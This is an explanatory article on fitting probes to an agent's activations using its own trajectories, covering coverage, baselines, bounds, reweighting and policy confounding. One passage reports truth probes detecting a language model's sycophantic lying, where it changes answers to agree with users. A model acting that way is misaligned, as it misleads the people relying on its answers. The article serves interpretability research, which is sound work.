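# Probing an agent's representations with data from its own trajectories

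## Probes, policies and the states an agent visits

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network carries inside it. An investigator runs the network on many inputs, records the numbers that its inner layers produce, and trains a much smaller model, called the probe, to predict some property of the input from those numbers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) reviews the method as one of the prominent ways of analysing networks that process language. Researchers also apply it to networks that act, such as programs that play games or carry out software tasks. Probing these networks is more complicated because their actions determine which situations they encounter, and therefore which situations appear in the probe's training data.

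### Activations and linear probes

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate lists, called activations, vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Researchers keep the weights frozen when they fit a probe so that fitting it cannot change the activations it measures.

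Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its usual form. For a layer with activations h, the probe computes

softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a table of weights with one row for each possible label, b is a list of offsets, and softmax is a function that turns the resulting scores into probabilities adding up to 1. Training adjusts W and b until the probe gives high probability to the correct labels. The probe does nothing to the activations except take weighted sums of them, and that makes it linear. The fitting problem is also convex, which means that the search for the best W and b cannot get stuck at a merely local optimum.

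Alain and Bengio compared such probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, their probes on the raw input misclassified 99% of validation images, while those on the last block of layers misclassified 31%. The later layers compute everything from the input, so they cannot contain more information about the photograph than it does, but they arrange that information so that a linear probe can use it more easily. A linear probe thus measures whether a property is easy to extract. If it scores low, the network may still hold the property in a less accessible form.

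The investigator scores a probe by checking its outputs, or readouts, only on data set aside before fitting. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) did this for 22 Atari games in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*. They took the true positions of enemies, balls and other objects from the games' memory, fitted each probe on 35,000 frames, used 5,000 more to decide when to stop training, and scored it on another 10,000.

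### States, policies and trajectories

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards. Theorists describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, a reward, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution ρ over first states. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Running the policy produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards, and one run from start to finish is an episode.

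The policy also settles how often each state occurs. Agarwal and colleagues define the discounted state-visitation distribution as

d^π(s) = (1 − γ) × [Pr(s₀ = s) + γ Pr(s₁ = s) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s) + …]

where Pr(s₁ = s), for instance, is the probability that an agent following π is in state s after one step. The powers of γ give later steps less weight, and the factor (1 − γ) makes the values for all states add up to 1. Someone who records activations at every step of an episode weights all steps equally, and so samples from the undiscounted counterpart, which *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies as the distribution that holds when agents interact with their environment. Both versions give zero to exactly the same states, and for probing those zeros are the main concern.

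Take a maze with six cells. From the start, the agent can enter a west corridor or an east corridor. The west corridor leads only to the exit. The east corridor leads to the exit too, but it also borders a pit. An agent that enters the exit or the pit stays there. The sixth cell is a vault with walls on every side. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always goes west and an agent that tosses a fair coin at every fork have these values of d^π:

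| Cell | Always west | Coin toss at each fork |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| West corridor | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| East corridor | 0 | 0.045 |
| Exit | 0.81 | 0.6075 |
| Pit | 0 | 0.2025 |
| Vault | 0 | 0 |

The maze is the same in both columns. Only the policy differs, and with it the data that an investigator would collect by watching.

Agarwal and colleagues use a distribution mismatch coefficient to measure how well one distribution covers another. For each state, they divide its frequency in the distribution of interest by its frequency in the distribution that supplies the data, and the coefficient is the largest of these ratios. If the coin-tossing agent supplies the data and the questions concern the always-west agent, the coefficient is 2, which is the ratio at the west corridor. If the agents swap roles, the coefficient is infinite, because the always-west agent supplies no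 data from the east corridor or the pit.

Possible states, reachable states and the states a policy visits are three different sets. A state is possible if the description of the environment includes it, as it includes the vault. It is reachable if some policy can get there by acting; *SUN* (2026), a paper on exploration, also requires the expected time to be bounded. By this test, the pit is reachable from the start, though not from inside the west corridor, and the vault is unreachable. A policy visits a state if its d^π is above zero there. The always-west agent could reach five of the six cells, but it visits only three.

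In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) call a state δ-significant if some policy reaches it with probability at least δ. In their five-state example, one state can't be reached at all and another can be reached with a probability of at most one in a million, so both are insignificant at δ = 10⁻⁵. Their algorithm may neglect such states because they barely change the expected reward when every reward lies between 0 and 1, as the paper assumes. That reasoning is a poor guide to a state in which a single wrong action does enormous harm.

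*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the state of a language-model agent as the whole history of the interaction: the task prompt, every action so far and every response from the environment. The same history rarely occurs twice, so coverage (whether a dataset includes enough of the relevant states) has to refer to kinds of state, such as those where the agent has just found a password, rather than to individual states.

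### Three kinds of probe dataset

An on-policy probe dataset contains activations from states that the probed agent reached by its own actions. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They fitted their probes on data from 3,000 of the agent's episodes and tested them on 1,000 more, played on levels from a separate set.

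An off-policy probe dataset contains states produced by another actor, such as a random player, a human or another model. The investigator feeds these states to the probed network and records its activations. A synthetic probe dataset contains states or texts that somebody constructed, such as a board set up by hand, and no actor need have reached them. In the maze, the coin-tossing agent's runs would provide off-policy data from the east corridor, but the investigator would have to create synthetic data for the vault by placing the agent inside.

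Data is on-policy here if the network under study chose the actions that produced it. Anand and colleagues gathered frames with a random player and, separately, with a trained agent that was made to act randomly at a rate of one step in five. The networks they probed were image encoders that chose no actions, so both sets of frames were off-policy in this sense.

In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) studied agents that had to steer a hidden automaton, a simple machine that changes state with every symbol, into an accepting state. The agents saw the symbols but never the machine's state. For each agent, Allchin fitted one probe to the agent's own rollouts (on-policy data) and another to uniformly random play (off-policy data). Allchin used both because a good on-policy score could arise either because the network tracks the automaton's state or because the agent keeps the automaton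 in a small set of states.

Labels can also depend on the policy. One property Bush and colleagues looked for is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square, and nobody can assign that label before the episode is over. To label a position from another player's game correctly, an investigator would have to let the probed agent play on from there.

### What a held-out score measures

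Suppose we train a probe on the always-west agent to detect whether the pit is next to the agent. The agent is never next to the pit in the data, so a probe that always outputs "no" scores 100% on held-out episodes. But that probe is wrong in the east corridor, the only place where the answer matters.

The held-out score is an average over the states the policy visits. The policy never visits the east corridor, so the probe could be wrong there without changing the score. More episodes from the same agent would only estimate the same average more precisely. The probe's output in the east corridor depends on where the activations there lie relative to those it was fitted to.

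Even for visited states, the score can be too high if the investigator assigns single steps to training and test at random. Consecutive steps of an episode are very similar, so most test steps then have near-copies among the training steps. Removing duplicates, as Anand and colleagues did, eliminates exact copies but not near-copies. The usual remedy is to assign whole episodes to one side, as Allchin does with a 70/30 split. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) applies the same principle to the orbits of a recurrence, the sequences of states that a fixed rule generates, because overlapping windows from one orbit share transitions.

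The effect of the split varies. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) fitted probes to recover a belief state, the probabilities that an ideal observer would give to the hidden states of a random process. Over 240 combinations of model and process, the median R² (the share of variance that the probe accounts for) was 0.986 when training and test positions alternated at random within a sequence. It fell only slightly, to 0.970 when the training positions formed one block and to 0.976 when the test positions came from a different sequence. For one process, however, R² fell steadily as a parameter of the process rose, but only under the two stricter splits.

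*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) splits its data by individual row. Its probe decodes position from test observations, but the paper acknowledges that this result does not measure generalisation to new episodes. Even splitting by episode can be inadequate if an agent attempts the same task several times, because a probe could learn to identify the task and base its prediction on how the other attempts ended. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), which probes a language-model agent for signs of failure, keeps all runs of a task on the same side of the train/test split.

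No way of splitting the episodes fixes poor coverage, though, because both halves come from the same policy. The always-west agent never visits the east corridor, so the corridor is missing from both halves.

### Baselines and control tasks

Raw accuracy means little when one label dominates. In many Sokoban positions there are a large number of squares that the agent will never step on again, and the correct label for these is "never". Suppose that they make up 95% of the data. A rule that ignores the network and always answers "never" then scores 95%. This is the majority-class baseline. Allchin corrects for it with a recovery score,

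(accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

which is 0 for a probe no better than the rule and 1 for a perfect one. A probe with 96% accuracy would have a recovery of only 0.2. Bush and colleagues instead report macro F1, which scores each label separately, counting both misses and false alarms, and then averages over the labels so that rare ones weigh as much as common ones.

Other baselines measure how well a probe performs without a trained network. Bush and colleagues fitted comparison probes to the raw board instead of the activations. Using frames from the random player, Anand and colleagues found a mean F1 of 0.14 for the majority rule and 0.82 for a network trained directly on the labels. Probes on an untrained network with random weights scored 0.44, so a score of 0.44 on that benchmark is not evidence that a network has learned anything.

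In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed the problem that a sufficiently flexible probe can use the activations merely to identify the input and then recall a memorised label. They detected this with a control task that uses arbitrary labels. For part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 possible tags, they gave each word in the vocabulary one random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word, so a probe could score well only by memorising the tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the control tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its 0.1-point gain on the real tags may well reflect the probe's greater power and nothing about the network.

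*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the method, pointing out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single tag in the control task, and that the best model for the control task is one that only memorises. The method therefore compares two rather different kinds of problem.

Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can do no better than chance on the control tag of a word absent from its training data. Similarly, if each state of an agent's environment had a random label, the control task would test for memorisation of visited states and provide no information about the rest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the target property, which seems too strong for data from a single policy. If an agent always walks a long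 maze by one fixed route without pausing, its distance to the exit and the number of steps it has taken determine each other. A probe for distance may then pick up a step count, with excellent selectivity, and give wrong distances as soon as the agent makes a detour.

### How many episodes a rare state needs

Policies are seldom as rigid as the always-west agent. Let that agent slip into the east corridor in 1 of 10,000 episodes, independently each time. The probability that n episodes all miss the corridor is 0.9999ⁿ. For 3,000 episodes, as many as Bush and colleagues used to fit their probes, this comes to about 0.74. Nearly three times out of four, a dataset of that size would contain no example at all. For a 95% chance of at least one visit, 0.9999ⁿ must fall to 0.05, so that

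n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

or about 30,000 episodes.

One visit to a state is not enough to both fit a probe and test it. If 30,000 episodes contain three visits on average, a 70/30 split by episode has only about a 52% chance of putting at least one visit in both the training and test sets. A 95% chance of at least thirty visits requires roughly 400,000 episodes, and thirty is still a modest number. Investigators may do better to steer the agent towards rarely visited states or to construct them.

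A state's absence from the recorded episodes is weak evidence that the agent never visits it. If a state doesn't appear in 3,000 episodes, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 at the 95% confidence level. An agent that runs a million episodes in use would enter even a 1-in-10,000 state about a hundred times. Such a state also has little effect on a probe's test accuracy when it does occur in the test data. If episodes last 100 steps and a visit takes one of them, the state accounts for one step in a million, so a probe that is always wrong there loses 0.0001 percentage points of accuracy.

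## What a readout fitted to visited states leaves undetermined

A probe's held-out score barely reflects its errors in some states. How large those errors can be depends on the activations in those states and on how the fitting procedure chooses among probes that fit the data equally well. The mathematics is simplest when the network's weights are fixed, so that the same input history always produces the same activations.

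### The error on a target distribution

Let the column vector h contain the activations in a given state. We assume there is a true readout w*, a column of weights whose weighted sum w*ᵀh = w*₁h₁ + w*₂h₂ + … equals the property in every state, visited or not. (An extra activation that is always 1 accounts for any offset.) A fitted probe has weights ŵ, so its error in a single state is (ŵ − w*)ᵀh, and its squared error is (ŵ − w*)ᵀhhᵀ(ŵ − w*).

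Let μ be the target distribution, which says how much each state counts in the conclusion that the investigator wants to draw. The weights are the same in every state, so averaging over μ changes only the middle factor:

err_μ = (ŵ − w*)ᵀ Σ_μ (ŵ − w*), where Σ_μ = E_μ[hhᵀ]

Σ_μ is the second-moment matrix of the activations, whose entry in row i and column j is the average product of activations i and j over the target states. Replacing μ with d^π gives Σ_π and err_π, the average squared error on visited states, which a held-out score estimates. Both errors come from the same mistake in the weights and differ only in the matrix.

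Now let v be a direction for which vᵀh = 0 in every visited state. Because of the constant activation, this includes directions in which the activations have a fixed value other than zero. Adding c·v to the probe's weights, for any number c, does not change its readouts on visited states. If the probe was exact before, its error on the target becomes c²vᵀΣ_μv, which grows without limit as c grows. The data do not constrain c, and more episodes from the same policy would not either.

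Regularisation, the part of a fitting procedure that favours some weights over others regardless of the data, determines c. For example, minimum-norm least squares selects the weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the training labels exactly. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the solution as Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, where each row of X holds the activations for one training sample and y holds the labels. This solution is a weighted sum of training activations, so its component along v is zero, and the probe fails to recover any component that w* has along v.

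Assuming a single w* for all states favours the probe, but a probe can fail badly even under this assumption. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) makes a similar assumption, that the same weights minimise the error on the training and target distributions.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose a network has two activations, x1 and x2, each equal to 1 or −1. The first records whether a door is locked, and the second records whether the lamp above it is red. The property of interest is the lock, so w* = (1, 0). The agent only uses a corridor where all the lamps work, so x2 = x1 in every visited state.

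Any weights of the form (a, 1 − a) then fit perfectly, because a·x1 + (1 − a)·x1 = x1. The sum of squares a² + (1 − a)² is smallest at a = ½, so minimum-norm least squares gives (½, ½). In a state with a locked door and a broken lamp, x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, so the readout is 0. The correct value is 1, so the squared error is 1.

The error formula gives the same answer. The weight error is ŵ − w* = (−½, ½). On visited states, every entry of Σ_π is 1, so err_π = ¼ − ½ + ¼ = 0. If the target consists only of the broken-lamp state, the diagonal entries of Σ_μ are still 1 but the off-diagonal entries are −1, so err_μ = ¼ + ½ + ¼ = 1.

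The weights are equal because the network stores the two features on the same scale. If it stored the lamp as 3·x2, the minimum-norm weights would be (0.1, 0.3), and the readout for the locked door with the broken lamp would be 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which is much closer to "unlocked". The network holds the same information in both cases, and both probes are perfect on visited states. A logistic probe with a penalty on squared weights has the same problem. When both features are on the same scale, it weights them equally by symmetry, so it gives the door in the broken-lamp state a 50% probability of being locked.

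A correlation that exists only because the agent follows a particular policy is called policy confounding, and it can also affect what a network itself learns. Correlations in a probe's training data are a problem outside reinforcement learning too. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the history of probes that classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that such probes fail on simple variations such as negated statements. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the probes may have found features that merely correlate with truth in the training data, just as the lamp correlates with the lock.

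### Directions with little variation

Policies usually leave a direction with little variation rather than none. Ridge regression, which adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the squared error, is a common choice here. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out the weight that it puts on each principal direction v of the activations:

weight = cov(v, label) / (var(v) + λ/n)

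Here n is the number of samples, and the covariance and variance are computed from the training data. The data determine the weight when the variance is much larger than λ/n, and the penalty determines it when the variance is much smaller.

Suppose the agent passes one broken lamp in 10,000 samples. The direction that separates lock from lamp now has a little variance, and the formula gives a readout of 2/(2 + λ) for a locked door with a broken lamp. Without a penalty, this is 1, the correct value. At λ = 1 it is about 0.67, and at λ = 10 it is about 0.17, although the probe remains nearly perfect on average over the visited states. But if the penalty is removed, any error in the label of that single sample carries over in full to the readout.

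Emneby and colleagues found this kind of overfitting when they fitted probes to Llama-2-7B's activations to predict the birth years of named people. They used 8,000 prompts, with 4,096 activations per prompt, and held out a fifth of the prompts. With birth years scaled to a variance of 1, the unpenalised probe had a mean squared error of 0.05 on the training prompts and 0.38 on the held-out prompts. A ridge probe had errors of 0.27 and 0.28. The held-out error revealed the overfitting here, but it can do so only to the extent that the held-out data vary in the affected directions.

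The errors can be very large on new data. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of robot policies, uses unpenalised probes to read the positions of the robot's wrist and the object it handles. When such a probe extrapolates, its R² can be a large negative number, meaning the probe does far worse than always guessing the average position. The study reports each of these large negative values as −1.

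More data help with a direction if the training data vary along it at all, but not otherwise. In simulations of minimum-norm regression, *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) raised the target distribution's variance in the low-variance directions to 5, 25 and 100 times that of the training data. Each increase raised the error, but the error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/n as the sample grew.

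### A bound from coverage

A simple inequality limits the damage for any probe, linear or not. Let e(s) be the probe's error in state s, which can be a squared error or the probability of a wrong label. All that matters is that it is never negative. Define

C = sup μ(s)/d^π(s)

which is the distribution mismatch coefficient with μ as the distribution of interest and d^π as the one that supplies the data (0/0 counts as 0). Then err_μ ≤ C·err_π. To prove it for finite C, multiply and divide by d^π(s):

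err_μ = Σ μ(s)e(s) = Σ [μ(s)/d^π(s)]·d^π(s)e(s) ≤ C·Σ d^π(s)e(s) = C·err_π

Agarwal and colleagues use this step in one of their proofs and call the result crude. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) define the corresponding ratio for state-action pairs and note that it is always at least 1. Both distributions sum to 1, so the target distribution cannot assign lower probability than the data distribution to every pair.

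Suppose that a group of dangerous states makes up 0.1% of visits and half of μ, and that the relative frequencies within this group, and within the remaining states, are the same under both distributions. The ratio is 0.5/0.001 = 500 for the dangerous states and about 0.5 for the others, so C = 500. A probe with 99.9% accuracy on visited states has err_π = 0.001, and the bound allows an error of 500 × 0.001 = 0.5 on the target. A probe that is wrong in every dangerous state and right everywhere else reaches this bound. To guarantee an error of at most 1% on the target, the probe would need 99.998% accuracy on visited states, and measuring an accuracy that high takes a very large test set.

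If the target includes a state that the policy never visits, C is infinite and the bound is uninformative. A similar result holds in offline reinforcement learning, where a program must learn a good policy from a fixed set of recorded data. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that produced the data if the coefficient for the optimal policy is infinite. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls coverage in this setting "inherited, not constructed". Someone who probes recorded episodes also inherits their coverage, although an investigator with access to the environment can usually collect more data.

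An infinite C does not always mean that a linear probe must fail. Agarwal and colleagues also define a relative condition number, which for a probe becomes

κ = sup (wᵀΣ_μw)/(wᵀΣ_πw)

over all possible weights w. Setting w = ŵ − w* shows that err_μ ≤ κ·err_π for squared error. Take two equally common visited states with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and one unvisited target state with activations (1, 1). C is infinite, but κ is only 4, because the new activations are a sum of familiar ones. For the lock and the lamp, κ is infinite as well: the weights (1, −1) give zero on every visited state and 2 on the broken-lamp state.

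Any guarantee from a finite κ depends on the assumption that w* is exact in the unvisited states, which visited data cannot test. In Agarwal and colleagues' bounds, κ multiplies only the error from estimating the weights on a limited sample, while a ratio of frequencies like C multiplies the error that remains even for the best linear function.

Investigators don't need labels to check how well the training data cover a state's activations. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* lists ridge leverage scores among the practical measures of coverage. The score of a state with activations h is hᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹h, where I is the identity matrix, and it is high when h points in a direction that the training data barely cover. With 1,000 visited samples and λ = 1, a working lamp scores about 0.001 and a broken one scores 2. A high score is a reason to distrust the readout, but a low score doesn't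 guarantee that the labels still follow w*.

### Reweighting the visited states

If dangerous states are rare in the data but not absent, an investigator can make each of them count for more. Importance weighting multiplies the error on each sample by μ(s)/d^π(s), both when fitting the probe and when scoring it. In the example above, each dangerous sample gets a weight of 500 and each ordinary one a weight of about 0.5. The expected value of the weighted error is then

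Σ d^π(s)·[μ(s)/d^π(s)]·e(s) = Σ μ(s)e(s) = err_μ

where the sums run over visited states. The last step is valid only if the policy visits every state in the target. Otherwise the unvisited states drop out of the sum, since no weight can be attached to a sample that does not exist. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) accordingly calls importance weighting inapplicable, without modification, when the training distribution does not cover the target.

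Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, propose such a modification. They split the target into a part inside the training data's range and a part outside it, apply weights to the inside part, and add an ordinary error term for the outside part. That term uses validation data from the target, so the method handles the outside part with new data and not with the weights.

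Even with full coverage, weighting does not always improve a probe. According to *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019), it helps in the limit of large samples only when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters is exactly right. Fitting such a probe trades accuracy on some states for accuracy on others, and weighting shifts this trade-off towards the target distribution. If an exact w* exists and the data determine it, weighted and unweighted fits both approach it as the sample grows.

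Weighting also makes estimates noisier. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

which equals the number of samples when all weights are equal. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 samples carry half the total weight. With the total set to 1, each of the ten has a weight of 0.05, and the other 9,990 share the remaining 0.5. The sum of squares is 10 × 0.05² + 9,990 × (0.5/9,990)² ≈ 0.025, so n_eff ≈ 40. As *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) puts the general point, an average in which a few samples have very large weights behaves as if it rested on far fewer observations. For a probe with about 90% accuracy, going from 10,000 samples to 40 raises the standard error from 0.3 to 4.7 percentage points.

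Forty, if anything, overstates the evidence, since everything the data show about the dangerous states comes from ten samples. If the probe is right on all ten, its true error rate there could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. That bound assumes the samples are independent, and ten consecutive steps of one episode would provide less evidence. With more uneven weights, the method can fail completely. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) points out that the standard guarantees require the average squared weight to be finite, a condition that often doesn't hold in practice.

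### Readout failure and missing representation

A probe can fail on target states for two reasons. In a readout failure, the network encodes the property in those states, but the fitted probe does not recover it. In a missing representation, the network does not encode the property there, so no probe could recover it. A better training set for the probe fixes only a readout failure.

A single probe trained on visited states cannot tell them apart. Compare the network that stores both the lock and the lamp with another that stores only the lamp. Let A be the visited states, where lock and lamp agree, and let B be target states in which they vary independently. Each network gets one minimum-norm probe trained on A and one trained on B, and these are the squared errors:

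| Network | Probe trained on | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock and lamp | A | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lock and lamp | B | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp only | A | 0 | 2 |
| Lamp only | B | 1 | 1 |

Always answering 0 would give an error of 1. For both networks, the probes trained on A are perfect on A and fail on B. The two networks' results differ only after the probes are refitted on B, when the error drops to zero for the network that stores the lock and stays at the level of a constant guess for the one that does not.

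The crossed test trains one probe on the on-policy distribution and another on the target distribution, then scores both probes on both distributions. The target-trained probe's held-out score on the target distribution is treated as a ceiling. If the ceiling is high and the on-policy probe scores far below it on the target distribution, the problem lies in the readout.

The ceiling can be misleading if the target has a correlation of its own. Suppose B contained only broken lamps, so x2 = −x1 throughout. A probe refitted on the lamp-only network would learn the weight −1 and score perfectly on B, but it would be wrong every time on A. Training a probe on A and B together distinguishes this network from the one that stores the lock. The probe finds the weights (1, 0) in the network that stores the lock, but in the lamp-only network no single weight on the lamp works on both A and B.

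In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison with truth probes on the language model Llama-3.3-70B. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. But probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user, and on a dataset where the prompt asks for false statements, so that a true one counts as the lie. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them. The network had therefore encoded the distinction, but training on narrower data had not produced a readout that worked generally.

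A probe trained on the dataset with the reversed expectation scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves a matching geometric result for a simple network. A shape probe trained on red objects works on blue ones to the extent that the shape directions for red and blue objects are aligned. If the alignment is negative, the probe points the wrong way for blue objects.

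Ying and colleagues tried to predict each probe's score on other data from the similarity between its weights and those of a probe trained on that data. Ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56% of the variance in the scores, while a version that weights each direction by the covariance of the test data accounted for 98%. The error formula suggests why, since Σ_μ also discounts differences between the probes' weights in directions where the target activations barely vary.

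Other datasets give similar results. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes for the correctness of answers scored between 0.39 and 0.66 when moved from one dataset to another, and between 0.73 and 0.91 after joint training, at least for instruction-tuned models with a billion or more parameters. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports that linear probes still perform well when fitted and tested on each distribution separately, even where transferred probes fail. In these cases, the drop in performance came mostly from the readout rather than from a missing representation. However, these results all concern text datasets and provide little evidence about how often an agent's network lacks a representation in states that its policy avoids.

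The ceiling also helps to judge a training set. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes to detect whether a language model's reply follows the user's instruction. Probes trained on 590 synthetic samples from a prompt that described only the concept had a mean AUROC of 0.71. Probes trained on the evaluation data itself reached 0.98, so the shortfall came from the synthetic samples.

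### What the ceiling leaves open

An agent may represent a property even when the ceiling is low, because the encoding may be nonlinear. Suppose that lock and lamp vary independently and the property is whether they agree. The best linear probe gives both features zero weight and does no better than a constant guess, though a probe with one small hidden layer could compute the answer exactly. The information may also be in another layer or spread over several. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) acknowledges this limit for its own probes.

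The refitted probe may have had too few samples. With ten target states and thousands of activations, a linear probe can typically fit any labels, so it may do poorly on new states even if the network encodes the property perfectly. Plotting the score against the number of training samples helps detect this. One of Checkervarty's ceilings was still rising at the largest sample size, so the paper reports it as a lower bound.

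It is also possible that the input no longer reveals the property, in which case no network could represent it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, studied small networks that combined the results of simulated studies and had to infer how much the true effects varied between them. Garg probed for a quantity that summarises how precise the studies are together. On a shifted distribution the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, which looks like a deterioration of the representation. But the best possible prediction from the full input had fallen too, from 0.82 to 0.47. Garg uses that figure as the ceiling, and as the floor takes what a chosen set of simple inputs can predict, which rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe's share of the range between them went from

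(0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01) ≈ 0.78 to (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09) ≈ 0.82

The data had become less informative, and the network extracted about as much of what remained as before.

A high ceiling also needs careful interpretation, because a refitted probe may succeed by reading the raw input. If the early layers of an agent's network pass on its observation mostly intact, a probe can use that copy to determine whether a door is locked, even in states where the later layers don't use it. The network doesn't even need to be trained for a probe to succeed this way. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two hidden variables through a fixed random transformation and then through a network with random, untrained weights. When the network had about 100 hidden units, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly.

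Comparison probes on the raw input and on an untrained network guard against this, but investigators have to refit them on the target states because the baseline can differ between distributions. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that its safety probes clearly outperformed a words-only baseline on one set of prompts but had a much weaker advantage on another.

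Testing a probe outside its training distribution gives further evidence about whether a network has learned a property. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, probes on random networks of small and moderate width did worse on this test than probes on trained networks. At large widths, probes on random networks did as well, so good transfer alone does not show that a network has learned the property.

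## How a settled policy changes what the network represents

An agent's policy affects what its network represents before anyone fits a probe. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes agents that settle on one way of acting and then stop using information they would need on any other route. The paper attributes this to policy confounding, which arises because a policy influences both the agent's earlier observations and its later ones. A network trained on the resulting data may not represent the property an investigator is looking for, and a probe fitted to the same data would not reveal that the property is missing.

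### Fewer variables for fewer states

Suau and colleagues describe a state by a set of variables, such as the agent's location and the colour of a light. If the agent can't observe everything at once, the set includes the whole history of observations and actions. A state representation Φ keeps some of these variables and discards the rest.

Φ is Markov if it keeps everything needed to predict the reward and its own next value. In symbols, for every state s and action a,

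R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a) and Pr(Φ(s′) | s, a) = Pr(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

where R is the reward and s′ is the next state. Two states that look the same under Φ must therefore give the same reward for the same action and lead on to the same places with the same probabilities. A Markov representation is minimal if it stops being Markov when any of its variables are removed.

A π-Markov representation must meet the same two conditions only in the states that the policy π visits and for the actions that π sometimes takes there. It is π-minimal if removing any of its variables would make it fail this weaker requirement.

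By Proposition 1 of the paper, for any policy π and any minimal representation, some π-Markov representation uses only variables from the minimal one, and in some cases fewer of them. The first part holds because a minimal representation meets the conditions in every state, including those π visits, so it is also π-Markov. The second part follows from the example of an agent that always stays put. It remains in the same state and receives the same reward at every step, so it needs no variables.

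That agent is useless, but the paper's main example shows that even a good policy does not always need every variable in the minimal representation.

### The Frozen T-Maze

The agent starts at the left end of a maze, where it sees a green or a purple signal. It has to travel right and enter the goal of the same colour. The reward is +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for every step. The agent observes its location at every step but sees the signal only at the start. Its network also receives past observations, so the agent can remember the signal.

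While the agent still moves at random, its location carries no information about the signal. The minimal representation therefore consists of the signal x₀ and the current location l, since predicting the final reward requires both. With practice, the agent settles on two of the shortest routes, taking the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. Every cell it enters after the start then belongs to only one of the two paths. An agent on the upper path must have seen green, so l alone predicts all later rewards and transitions. The network can ignore the signal and choose every remaining action from the location without losing any reward.

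This works only if the two paths never share a cell, because otherwise the agent would need the signal again where they separate.

Suau and colleagues define confounding with the do-operator, a notation from causal inference for setting a variable by intervention instead of observing it. A policy confounds a representation if observing Φ(s) and setting Φ(s) lead to different predictions. An agent that we observe in the green goal under the optimal policy has always earned +1, but if we put an agent there regardless of the signal it saw, the reward may be +1 or −1. By Theorem 1 of the paper, the policy confounds any π-Markov representation that uses fewer variables than a minimal Markov one. Suau and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Without confounding, the π-Markov conditions would hold in all states, so the smaller representation would be Markov and the larger one would not have been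 minimal.

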